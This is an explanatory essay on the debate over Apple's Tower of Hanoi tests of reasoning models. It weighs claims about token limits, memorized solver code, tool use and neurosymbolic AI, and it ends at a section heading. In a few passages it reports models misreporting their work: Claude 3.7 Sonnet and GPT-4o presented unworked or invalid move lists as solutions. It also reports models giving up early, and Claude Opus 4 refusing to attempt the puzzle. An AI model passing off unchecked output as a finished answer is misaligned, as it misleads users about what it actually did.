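# Gary Marcus's memorized-code reply on Tower of Hanoi and reasoning models

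## What did Apple's Tower of Hanoi test ask of reasoning models, and what did it find?

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. In June 2025, researchers at Apple used it and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate text before answering. The models solved small towers but failed at towers of about eight disks. Defenders replied that the same models can easily write a short program that solves the puzzle at any size. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and later the Apple researchers, responded that such programs are common online, so a model that produces one may only be repeating its training data.

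Marcus is a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University who has argued since 1998 that neural networks handle cases like those in their training data but tend to break down outside that range. In his first response to the Apple paper, *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, he called the result "pretty devastating" to large language models (LLMs), though he phrased the title as a question.

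### The puzzle and its solution

The disks all differ in size and start on the first peg, stacked from the largest at the bottom to the smallest on top. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg. The player moves one disk at a time, taking the top disk from one peg and putting it on another, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

The usual solution is recursive, which means that it solves the puzzle by way of a smaller copy of the same puzzle. Suppose a player already knows how to move a tower of N − 1 disks from any peg to any other. To move N disks, the player first moves the top N − 1 onto the spare peg, then moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the N − 1 disks from the spare peg onto the largest. The largest disk never gets in the way, since any other disk may lie on it. The same recipe takes care of the N − 1 disks, then of N − 2, and so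 on down to a tower of no disks, which needs no moves. Written in the programming language Python, the whole method fits into a solver function of six lines:

```python
def hanoi(n, source, target, spare):
    if n == 0:
        return []
    return (hanoi(n - 1, source, spare, target)
            + [[n, source, target]]
            + hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, source))
```

The function returns a list of moves. Each move consists of three numbers: the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. Disk 1 is the smallest, and the pegs are 0, 1 and 2. For three disks the call is `hanoi(3, 0, 2, 1)`, and working through it by hand gives seven moves:

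1. Disk 1 goes from peg 0 to peg 2.
2. Disk 2 goes from peg 0 to peg 1.
3. Disk 1 goes from peg 2 to peg 1.
4. Disk 3 goes from peg 0 to peg 2.
5. Disk 1 goes from peg 1 to peg 0.
6. Disk 2 goes from peg 1 to peg 2.
7. Disk 1 goes from peg 0 to peg 2.

Moves 1 to 3 carry the two smaller disks to the spare peg, move 4 shifts the largest disk, and moves 5 to 7 bring the two smaller disks back on top of it.

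No solution can be shorter than the recipe's. Here T(N) is the fewest moves that N disks need. The largest disk must move at least once, and it can do so only when the other N − 1 disks are all on one peg, out of its way. Getting them there takes at least T(N − 1) moves. After the largest disk's last move, the other disks must move onto it, which takes at least T(N − 1) more. So T(N) is at least 2T(N − 1) + 1, and since the recipe uses exactly that many moves, the two are equal. Starting from T(0) = 0, the next values are 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31, which fit the formula 2^N − 1. The formula holds for every N because 2(2^(N−1) − 1) + 1 = 2^N − 1. Eight disks therefore need 255 moves, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767.

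The function has the same six lines for three disks as for fifteen, and only the number in the call changes. The move list roughly doubles with each added disk. The later dispute depends on this difference between the short function and the list of moves it generates.

A larger tower also takes no extra ingenuity, only more bookkeeping, because the same simple rule solves a tower of any size. On every odd-numbered move, the player shifts the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction around the three pegs (the direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even). On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

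Programming teachers like the puzzle for its short recursive solution. In *Towers of Hanoi*, a University of Vermont course page, Cafiero calls it "one of the great, canonical puzzles" for teaching recursion and gives a complete Python solver much like the one above, with a function call that runs it for three disks.

### How Apple ran the test

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) objected that researchers mostly tested reasoning models on well-known mathematics and coding problems. Those problems or their answers may be in the models' training data, which is known as contamination. They cited AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Human contestants did better on the 2025 exams than on the 2024 exams, but the models did worse, as one would expect if the older questions had leaked into the training data.

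Apple's researchers chose Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping (swapping two rows of counters), River Crossing (ferrying pairs of people under restrictions on who may be left with whom) and Blocks World (restacking blocks into a given order). An experimenter can make these puzzles harder by changing one number while the rules stay the same, and a program can check every step of an answer. The researchers also wanted to avoid contamination, where test problems already appear in a model's training data. That reason is weak for Tower of Hanoi, because the puzzle is more than a century old and its solution is a textbook exercise, so control over the size of the problem is the stronger reason to use it.

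Apple's researchers compared models in matched pairs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without "thinking", the developers' name for the intermediate text. The Chinese company DeepSeek has a reasoning model, R1, and an ordinary counterpart, V3. Some experiments also included OpenAI's o3-mini at its medium and high settings, and a smaller model distilled from R1. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer, where a token is a short word or part of one.

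The prompt for Tower of Hanoi contained the rules, the seven-move solution for three disks as an example, and a demand that the final answer include "the complete list of moves" in a fixed format. It also told the models to write out the full list for any candidate solution they explored while thinking. A solver function did not count as an answer. The authors' software searched each response for a bracketed list of moves and passed that list to a simulator, which tested four things at every move:

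- that the peg numbers lay between 0 and 2
- that the source peg held a disk
- that the disk in question was on top
- that it did not land on a smaller one

The simulator compared the final position with the goal. A single illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but a legal solution counted as correct even if it took more moves than necessary.

A model therefore scored only if it wrote out at least 2^N − 1 moves without an error. The score did not separate knowing the method from carrying it out, so a model that knew the recursion but misplaced a disk at move 200 got the same zero as one that did not know the method.

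### What the models did

With thinking switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks, which take 31 moves. Marcus read Apple's charts as showing that its accuracy was under 80 percent at seven disks and that it almost never succeeded at eight. He found o3-mini at its high setting no better. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better. In a later revision of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues gave its accuracy at eight disks as 18.2 percent and reported that it began to fail at nine. They called this fall to zero or near zero a "collapse" and found one in every reasoning model they tested, at a puzzle size that varied by model.

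Accuracy should drop somewhat as disks are added, even if a model's error rate per move stays constant. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* that if a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of getting the whole list right is about p raised to the number of moves. Adding one disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that is right 70 percent of the time at seven disks should then be right about 49 percent of the time at eight. Claude's accuracy fell much further, so a constant error rate per move does not explain the whole drop.

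On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of moderate size. Both kinds failed on the hardest puzzles, though the extra text let the reasoning models solve larger puzzles before they failed.

Shojaee and colleagues also counted the tokens that the models spent on thinking. The count rose with the size of the puzzle but unexpectedly began to fall near the point where accuracy collapsed, although the models were well below their token limits. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of a basic limit on these models' ability to use extra computation, but the counts alone do not show why a model stops early.

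For Claude, the researchers could extract candidate solutions from the thinking text and run them through the simulator. With one to three disks, Claude often found the right answer early, then explored wrong ones. With four to seven disks, its candidates got somewhat better as the text went on. With eight or more, it almost never produced a correct solution at any point in the text, so the failure was not caused by miscopying a correct solution into the final answer.

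But the number of moves does not fully explain the models' failures. They were right more than half the time on Hanoi towers that needed around a hundred moves, yet they failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing problems are rare on the web and so were rare in the models' training data. If that is right, part of the success on small Hanoi towers may also come from familiarity, and the puzzles did not eliminate the influence of training data.

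*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), by a second group, reports a similar result when the model writes the complete solution in one pass. It covers towers of up to eight disks and puts the limit at roughly seven to eight for Claude 3.7 and for DeepSeek V3.1, a later DeepSeek model than the ones Apple used. The Hanoi finding therefore seems to hold outside Apple's set-up, at least for models of that generation when they have to write the list of moves in one pass.

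These scores come from 2025 models and are now out of date, but newer models show the same general pattern. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, and again found high accuracy on small problems and sharp drops beyond a size that depended on the puzzle. The eight-disk barrier, however, was specific to certain models working in a certain way. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got language models to solve a tower of twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They gave each move to a separate model call, drew repeated answers until one led all others by a set number of votes, and discarded responses whose form suggested they were unreliable. Relatively small models without any reasoning training were enough. The experiment shows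 that the individual moves are well within the ability of quite modest models, but not that one model could write the whole list by itself, because the designers supplied the division into steps and the error correction.

### What the authors concluded

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond certain levels of complexity, and they wrote of fundamental limitations. They found it especially telling that the models did no better when the prompt spelled out the algorithm. They were more cautious about the future of the approach, writing only that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers". They also acknowledged that puzzles cover a narrow range of reasoning tasks, and that they ran most of their experiments on closed models through the companies' interfaces, which limited what they could learn about the models'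 internal workings. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the two lead authors, went further in a message that Marcus published, saying that the models' "process is not logical and intelligent".

Marcus thought the paper's one real weakness was that many people also fail at eight disks, but he did not think this excused the models' failures. He argued that people built computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably, and that a system meant to reach general intelligence should combine that reliability with human adaptability. He thought conventional algorithms remain better at such work, and that a language model can at most write Python code to make up for its weakness, which he said it does not always manage.

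## What did the function-writing defense claim, and does it hold?

Marcus treated a model's ability to write Python as a way around its weakness. Many critics of the Apple paper thought a model that writes a correct solver function has understood the puzzle, so its failure to print hundreds of moves must have a more mundane cause than poor reasoning.

The most widely shared version of this function-writing defense appeared in Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a few days after the Apple paper came out. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of the text. Lawsen contributed the main idea, ran the experiments and spotted a flaw in Apple's River Crossing puzzles. Lawsen thought Claude had done enough to be first author, but the preprint server's rules did not allow it.

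### The Lua experiment

Lawsen asked four models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5) to write a function in Lua, a small programming language, that would print the solution to the puzzle with fifteen disks. Lawsen reported "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens per answer, but did not give a success rate or the number of trials. Lawsen explained in a footnote that the budget did not allow enough trials for solid statistics. Lawsen also said that Apple had tested the same models, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in both sets.

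Asking for fifteen disks makes Lawsen's task no harder, because the same solver function works for three disks or fifteen. In Apple's test, going from three disks to fifteen makes the answer 4,681 times longer. Lawsen presented the result as high accuracy on puzzles that the models had previously failed, but the models did a different task, and the computer running the function would do all the work that Apple was measuring. The small sample is a lesser problem, because Apple's researchers did not dispute that models can write the function.

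The experiment does support a narrower claim, that if a model can write the general method on request, it doesn't fail to list the moves for eight disks because it lacks the method. Apple's results fit this, since spelling out the algorithm in the prompt did not help the models. Some critics replied that the algorithm could not have helped because the models already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues answered by running the same experiment on Checker Jumping, which they thought was less familiar to the models, and again found no meaningful improvement. However, the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping was a backtracking search, which tries possible moves and retreats from dead ends. A model that follows it by hand still has to do a lot of searching, so this is a weak test of whether a ready-made procedure helps.

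The defense holds only if the models knew the method and something unrelated to reasoning ability explains why they did not produce the moves.

### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen's first candidate explanation was the limit on output length. Lawsen later used OpenAI's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, to arrive at an estimate of about 10 tokens per move. The third column of this table uses that figure to estimate the tokens needed to print the move list once. The last column shows how many tokens a model would need if it reprinted the whole list so far after every move, as Lawsen originally assumed.

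| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Tokens with constant reprinting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 20,160 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 81,280 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 326,400 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | about 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | about 336 million |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | about 5.4 billion |

A complete list of moves for eight disks takes up 4 percent of the 64,000 tokens that the Claude and DeepSeek models could use. The list exceeds that limit only with thirteen or more disks, so none of these models could have written out the full solution for fifteen disks, however well they reasoned.

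The last column assumes that the model reprints the list after every move. It writes one entry, then two, then three, up to M entries after the Mth move, for a total of M(M + 1)/2. At 10 tokens per entry, that is 5M(M + 1) tokens, or roughly 5 × 4^N for N disks. The total passes 64,000 tokens at seven disks, which is close enough to the observed collapse to look like an explanation.

But several readers pointed out to Lawsen that models go straight to the final list. Apple's results also contradict the estimate, because Claude often solved seven disks, which would have taken over 81,000 tokens on this assumption. Lawsen also made an arithmetic slip, stating 5 tokens per move but using formulas that implied 10. The wrong assumption came from a person who had reviewed a draft, while Claude's own draft had used the simpler count.

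In the second version, Lawsen moved the old estimate to an appendix and conceded that the collapse "occurs well before these theoretical limits". Lawsen kept the conclusion but now argued that the models failed because they chose to stop early, perhaps misjudging how much room they had. As evidence, Lawsen cited a Twitter user's replication in which a model broke off a Hanoi solution with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

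Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also blamed the output limit. The three work for Pfizer but wrote in a personal capacity. They estimated 8 tokens per move and calculated that a solution would reach the limit at about thirteen disks. The models Apple tested failed at eight or nine disks, not at about thirteen as the three said. They were right that thinking text counts toward the same limit, and they estimated that it takes 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for moderately hard puzzles. But even 20,000 tokens of thinking plus a move list for eight disks would use little more than a third of the limit.

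Khan and colleagues also pointed out that small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99.99 percent of the time has only a 44 percent chance of solving the puzzle with thirteen disks. But it would solve eight disks about 97 percent of the time, so error rates that low cannot explain Apple's result.

### Apple's answers

In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models went wrong long before they ran short of space. With eight disks, the first bad move typically came around move 40 of 255 (around 50 elsewhere in the paper). With ten disks, it typically came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. A model that merely stopped early would have left an unfinished list with no mistakes in it. At eight disks, the first mistake came not much later than the 31 moves that Claude almost always got right with five disks.

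They also discarded answers that did not follow the requested format, which should have removed outright refusals. But a model could still have given up on working through the puzzle and filled in a list carelessly, which is one version of Lawsen's explanation.

The second reply concerned randomness. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, but with its temperature setting at zero, it always picks the most probable one. If occasional unlucky picks were ruining long lists, temperature zero should have helped. Shojaee and colleagues tried it with DeepSeek-R1, and the model collapsed at eight disks, one disk earlier than with ordinary sampling. So random picks were not the main cause, at least for this model. The result doesn't show that the model can't reason, though, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

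Third, they removed all towers of more than twelve disks from the paper. Twelve is the largest size at which the full list of moves fits into 64,000 tokens at Lawsen's rate. The removal was a real concession, because failures above that size are not evidence about reasoning, but it does not affect the collapse at eight disks.

Lawsen's better argument is that the number of moves, which Apple used to measure difficulty, is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is. Hanoi needs many moves, but each one takes only a trivial decision. Shojaee and colleagues largely agree, and say they mostly compare sizes within one puzzle, not across puzzles. But if each move is trivial, a model's mistake around move 40 is harder to excuse.

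### The comment began as a joke

Lawsen later wrote in an online essay that the comment had not started out as a serious rebuttal. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen describing it as "intended as obvious satire". Lawsen realized that readers could not tell it from serious work when a researcher said that conference reviewers regularly receive submissions of about this quality. The Decoder, an online publication about AI, reported that Lawsen found the paper's sudden popularity "kind of scary".

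Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used this to dismiss the comment as "an error-ridden joke". That was a fair warning to people sharing the comment without checking it. But an argument's origin doesn't make it wrong, and these arguments are easy to check. The reprinting estimate fails because models don't write that way, and it would fail even if Lawsen had meant it seriously. Other parts hold up, such as the objection that Apple tested River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which is unsolvable. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs, adding that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward anyway.

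The second version is also more than a joke. In it Lawsen corrected the errors, answered objections and continued to defend the main conclusion.

### Chan's more careful version

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made a stronger case after rerunning part of Apple's test. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically wrote that the task would take too many tokens to do by hand. It then gave the correct algorithm and finished with an incorrect list of moves that it had not worked out. Claude Opus 4, in the ordinary chat app, regularly refused to try.

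The defense offers a simple explanation for one of Apple's stranger findings, that models think less as the puzzles get harder. Chan, quoted in The Decoder, saw "evidence of good judgment" because the models recognize that thousands of steps would be error-prone and look for an alternative. This habit is not surprising, since developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and coding problems, where carrying out an algorithm by hand for hundreds of steps is rarely a good strategy.

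The reproduction explains Claude's behavior on the larger puzzles better than it explains the collapse itself. Chan described this behavior from nine disks upward, but Claude was already failing almost every time at eight. Its thinking text at eight disks contained attempted solutions, nearly all wrong, so it had not simply declined the task. Chan also didn't count how often each behavior occurred. Even if the model was sensible to avoid the work, presenting a wrong list as the answer is still a fault.

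In his second argument, Chan asked why anyone should judge the language model alone and not the whole system. Chat products already include code interpreters, tools that run the programs a model writes, and a model with one can solve the puzzle easily. Chan accepted that no model of the time could print all 32,767 moves for fifteen disks, and that there may be a real limit on how long a model can carry out steps without tools. He did not think this meant that models cannot reason in a general way, partly because he rejected a sharp division between reasoning and memorization.

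Whether a model can solve the puzzle by writing a program is the right question for someone who wants to know what an AI product can do. Apple's researchers wanted to measure other abilities, and they replied that allowing tools would reveal nothing about those. Chan's argument shows that the collapse is a poor guide to what a model can do with ordinary software, but not that the model worked out the program for itself.

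### Experiments without the long answer

If the length of the answer was the obstacle, models should do better when they can give it in pieces. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on towers of three to ten disks, with ten trials at each size. They asked for a fixed number of moves at a time, and each new prompt started from the position the last one had reached. Each answer could be short, but the model still failed consistently on towers of about eight disks or more.

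They also had two copies of the model take turns, sharing a memory of the moves so far. This worked worse, and performance began to drop at just four disks. In most trials the copies made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

These results are strong evidence that output length isn't the whole explanation. But they don't test execution alone, because working in pieces adds another difficulty. A model that starts mid-solution has to figure out where it is in the overall plan, while a model that writes the full list can follow the recursion from the beginning.

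Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested Gemini on River Crossing, using only solvable versions. It reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. The hardest cases were much smaller, with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Gemini could evidently produce a correct list of moves nearly as long as the Tower of Hanoi solution for eight disks when the pattern was easy enough.

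In the second experiment, from *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 played Hanoi one move at a time by calling a tool. The software blocked illegal moves and returned the new position after every call, and the models could see their full history. They no longer had to keep track of the disks, yet they collapsed with fewer disks than when they wrote the solution in one go. They fell into loops, and at eight disks they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40 percent of the time when they returned to a position they had already reached.

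The researchers suggested that writing the whole solution at once may be easier because models can draw on solutions memorized from training data. If so, even a correct move list may involve some retrieval. Their evidence is limited. They ran each test only once, used at most eight disks, and ran the move-by-move games without extended thinking. The tool could only move disks, not run code, so the experiment does not test Chan's proposal. It is relevant to the token limit, because the researchers allowed 30,000 tokens for the one-pass solutions, less than half of Apple's limit, and no answer was cut off.

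Splitting up the answer did work in the million-step experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, where the designers supplied the steps and the error correction. Splitting is not enough if the model still has to keep track of where it is in the plan.

Only Khan and colleagues let models write and run code, and they used River Crossing instead of Hanoi. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed every non-trivial version they tried and sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With Python, o4-mini solved versions with two to five pairs, and so did GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, usually by writing a systematic search program.

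The two models differed at twenty pairs with a boat for four, where a full search was no longer practical. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty shortcut and presented the invalid result as a solution. The first plan from o4-mini was also wrong, but it tested the plan in a simulation, found the failure, switched to a method that moves people in pairs, and checked the new solution before answering. Khan and colleagues called the lack of ability to act through tools an "agentic gap" and argued that Apple had measured this gap, not a limit on reasoning.

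Their evidence is individual chat logs, which show that a model can correct itself this way but not how often it does. The puzzle was also easier than its size suggests, since Gemini, without running any code, solved versions with the same boat and five times as many pairs. Still, o4-mini did more than produce a familiar program. It found a mistake in its first attempt and replaced the method, which Lawsen's request for a Lua function didn't require.

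## What did Marcus and Apple's authors reply, and is the argument sound?

In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (June 2025), Marcus accepted that models can solve some of Apple's puzzles by writing code, but he didn't think this answered Apple's criticism of them. He wrote that Apple wanted to see how reasoning models explore possible solutions unaided, not how well they use "preexisting code retrieved from the web". He also claimed success through code as a win for neurosymbolic AI, an approach he has promoted for decades that combines neural networks with explicit symbolic procedures such as programs.

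Marcus illustrated the point about retrieved code with a math exam. A student who has to integrate by hand might complain that software gives the answer instantly, but the teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands integration. Marcus thought Apple was likewise testing whether models understand Tower of Hanoi.

The analogy fits a student who runs someone else's software, but not one who writes the integration program without copying it. The two sides disagree about whether the model copied its function. Apple's test was also an odd way to measure understanding, since a teacher would normally set a few integrals, not 255 in a row with a zero for any mistake.

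Marcus added that "downloading" code without understanding it helps less with new problems. The worry is fair in principle, but models have since succeeded on problems well beyond textbook ones. The computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Apple's version

Shojaee and colleagues made much the same argument in an appendix to their revised paper, where they explained why they had not allowed tools. They wrote that solutions to their puzzles "likely exist in models' training data as standard implementations", and they repeated the exam analogy almost exactly. Their wording is better than Marcus's because a model without a search tool can't download anything while it answers, but it can reproduce code from its training data.

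Shojaee and colleagues also appealed to the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, so well that people outside think the person knows the language. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that a model, too, can use tools effectively without comprehension. But the person in the room carries out a procedure step by step without error, which is what Apple asked models to do in its own test. If Searle is right, a perfect list of 255 moves wouldn't show understanding either.

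In the appendix, the researchers also asked how anyone can expect a model to write complex code if it can't reliably carry out steps by itself. This argument has held up poorly, because programming skill has evidently grown without long step-by-step execution becoming reliable. In April 2026 Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, called Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code "impressive and possibly game-changing", while Utsho and colleagues were finding that performance still dropped sharply on long puzzles in models as recent as GPT-5 Pro.

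Shojaee and colleagues acknowledged that tools become valuable when no code for a problem is known and the model has to develop it. So they object only to counting familiar code as evidence.

Other people saw signs of memorization too. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus quoted the software engineer Gorgi Kosev, who called LLMs "decent solvers of already solved problems". Chan, who defended the models, thought memorization offered the best case for Apple's paper. He noticed that models seemed to do much better on a small River Crossing puzzle when it was worded with the traditional "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals" than with Apple's "actors and agents". Sometimes they gave the right answer even when their thinking text had not found it. Chan took this as a sign that they had memorized the solution.

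### Two conclusions from the same premises

The memorized-code reply can be set out in four steps:

1. Solver functions for Tower of Hanoi are common in the data on which developers train models.
2. A model can reproduce common text without working it out.
3. A model would therefore probably write a correct solver function whether or not it could derive one from the rules.
4. A result that is about equally likely either way is poor evidence for either.

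To justify leaving code out of their test, Shojaee and colleagues need only the weaker conclusion that writing the function is poor evidence of reasoning. Marcus goes further when he describes the code as retrieved and downloaded, because he assumes that the model only retrieved the function.

A likelihood ratio shows how much the premises establish. Here it is the chance that a model able to derive the method writes a correct function, divided by the chance that a model able only to reproduce known code does. A ratio near 1 means that a correct function hardly favors either kind of model. The percentages in this table are invented, and both rows assume an observer who starts 50 percent confident that the model can derive the method.

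| Puzzle | Model that can derive the method succeeds | Model that can only reproduce code succeeds | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 51% |
| A puzzle with no published solver | 60% | 3% | 20 | 95% |

Abundant code raises the third column and pushes the ratio toward 1, so the weak conclusion holds. But with a ratio near 1, an observer who began 90 percent confident that the model could derive the method would stay at about 90 percent, and one who began at 10 percent would stay at about 10. The strong conclusion requires a ratio far below 1, and the abundance of code gives no reason to think that a correct function is much more likely to come from a model that can't derive the method than from one that can.

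A model that could either retrieve the Tower of Hanoi function from memory or derive it may well retrieve it, since that is less work. Even proof that the model retrieved the function once would not show that it couldn't derive it.

### Can abundance count against success and failure alike?

In his first post on the Apple paper, Marcus called it "truly embarrassing" that LLMs can't reliably solve Hanoi, and added that many libraries of source code for it are freely available online. A few days later he discounted the models' success with code because such code is available. He can seem to be counting the code's availability against the models whether they fail or succeed.

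The judgments that passing an open-book exam proves little and that failing one is damning are consistent as far as probability goes. With the invented figures for Hanoi, a model that can only reproduce code is five times as likely to write a wrong function as a model that can do more (5 percent versus 1 percent). A wrong function would therefore cut the observer's confidence that the model can do more from 50 percent to about 17 percent, while a correct one would raise it by only one point. The loss is much larger than the gain because nearly every model of either kind would pass.

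But free code libraries help a model write the function, and the models did that correctly. They failed to produce the move list. Having the source code helps with the list only if the model can run the program or trace it by hand for 255 moves. The libraries therefore support the defenders' claim that the models knew the method, and the remaining embarrassment is their failure to execute it.

### People learn it from textbooks too

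Most programmers learned the Hanoi recursion in a course rather than working it out themselves, and nobody concludes from this that they don't understand it. If a solution's presence in someone's training ruled out understanding, people wouldn't understand most of what they know.

This objection is good against the strong conclusion but much less effective against the weak one, because a careful teacher wouldn't accept a recited function as proof that a student understood, either. The teacher would change a rule, start the disks in an unusual position or ask why the method works.

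The same function is also weaker evidence of understanding when a model writes it than when a person does. People can memorize only a few programs word for word, so a student who writes many correct ones has probably understood something about programming. A model has trained on far more code than anyone could read, so it is more likely to succeed by reproducing code it has seen.

Chan's objection is more fundamental, because he rejects the choice between memorizing and generalizing. On his account, a learner may first memorize single cases, then learn shallow rules of thumb, and finally learn rules that apply much more widely. People catch balls without solving differential equations, and most mathematicians rely on intuition rather than formal proofs. Chan says that anyone with limited computing power has to rely on what worked before, so the useful question is how widely the learned rules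 apply.

If he is right, "the model only retrieved it" is often a badly formed claim, since there may be no clear line between recalling a program and understanding it. The weak conclusion still holds, though. Success on Tower of Hanoi is little evidence of how far a model's rules extend, because the puzzle is about as close to the training data as a programming task can be. Chan also took the models' ability to explain the solution as a sign that they understand it, but textbooks explain the solution as often as they give it, so a model could have recalled the explanation too. Answering Chan's own question would require less familiar problems.

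### Giving the models the algorithm

Apple's experiment with the algorithm in the prompt seems to avoid the question of where the method comes from. The researchers gave the model the algorithm in pseudocode, a program written in near-ordinary language. They reminded the model to track the top disk on each peg and invited it to use the algorithm as a scratchpad. They expected this to improve results, because finding a solution should take much more computation than following one, but it didn't help. Mirzadeh emphasized this experiment in his message to Marcus, writing that "all it has to do is follow the steps".

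Shojaee and colleagues interpreted the result as a failure to execute the algorithm. Chan was among the critics who thought the models already knew the algorithm, and he thought the difficulty was carrying it out by hand for hundreds of steps.

Apple's memorized-code reply supports Chan's point, because a model gains little from seeing a standard solution in the prompt if it was already in the training data. Shojaee and colleagues described Checker Jumping as less familiar when they repeated the experiment on it. But in their answer about tools, they wrote that solutions to the puzzles in their study are very well established, and they made no exception for Checker Jumping. Both statements can be true, since a solution can be well established and still rarer than Hanoi's, but each weakens the other.

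The two readings are also similar in that both imply the models had the method but could not, or did not, carry it through. Apple and Chan disagree about whether long execution by hand is part of reasoning at all.

One result supports Apple's view that the length of the move lists doesn't fully explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. A system that applied one procedure with a steady error rate should get about equally far in both cases. Chan's rerun suggests an explanation, though, since a list that Claude filled in without working out the moves could go wrong at any point.

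The pseudocode was also harder to follow than it needed to be. It calls itself, so a model tracing it for eight disks has to keep track of up to eight unfinished calls in order. The alternating rule, which moves the smallest disk on every odd-numbered turn, requires only the current position and the turn number. If models given that rule still failed at eight disks, Apple's reading would be much stronger.

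### Is success through code a win for neurosymbolic AI?

Marcus also argued that program code is symbolic, so if models can reliably solve the puzzles with code but not without it, the credit belongs to the combination of neural models and symbolic code. He called this a "huge win for neurosymbolic AI", but added that current systems do not yet combine the two reliably or generally.

This is compatible with the memorized-code reply, even though the same success is nearly worthless under that reply, because a hybrid can solve a puzzle even if its neural half merely recalled the program. But the success is then a smaller one, since a neural network that only recalls known programs, joined to an interpreter that runs them, will solve known problems and not many others.

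Marcus (2025) filled in the missing step that July in his newsletter post *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. He wrote that the system that writes the code is still "highly dependent on similarity to training examples", so the results can be astonishing on familiar problems and buggy or flawed elsewhere. This makes his two answers coherent and commits him to a testable prediction about unfamiliar problems.

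In the post, Marcus found that OpenAI's o3, which can call a Python interpreter, built correct crossword grids with code, while ChatGPT without code listed "REACT" as a down entry where the grid read "RCRCT". For Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, he relied on a launch chart in which scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark, leveled off as computing power grew but rose sharply once the model had tools. The crossword test is informal, and Marcus admitted that the chart's units were unclear. Both still support his modest claim that tools help a great deal, which Chan had also made.

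But the defenders' evidence was that a model can write the function, as in Lawsen's Lua test. A symbolic interpreter is needed only to run the program. The neural network produces a correct symbolic procedure by itself, which weakens Marcus's argument at least as much as it supports it.

By April 2026 he was applying the label more widely. After Claude Code's source code leaked, Marcus pointed to a component of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, built largely from conventional if-then rules, and wrote that the product is better "because it is neurosymbolic" and not because of scaling. The leak shows that the product contains a lot of ordinary code. To learn how much of the improvement comes from that code and how much from a better language model, someone would have to run the same software with an older model, or the same model with simpler software, and Marcus cited no such comparison.

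In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus make the wider case that scaling is not enough, citing large models' persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. Other prominent researchers disagree. Scientific American reports that Yann LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, and that Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing prize, thinks adding a more manually crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". A solver function that a network wrote for itself isn't manually crafted in Sutton's sense, so Sutton's side could also cite the Hanoi result as support.

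### The robot study

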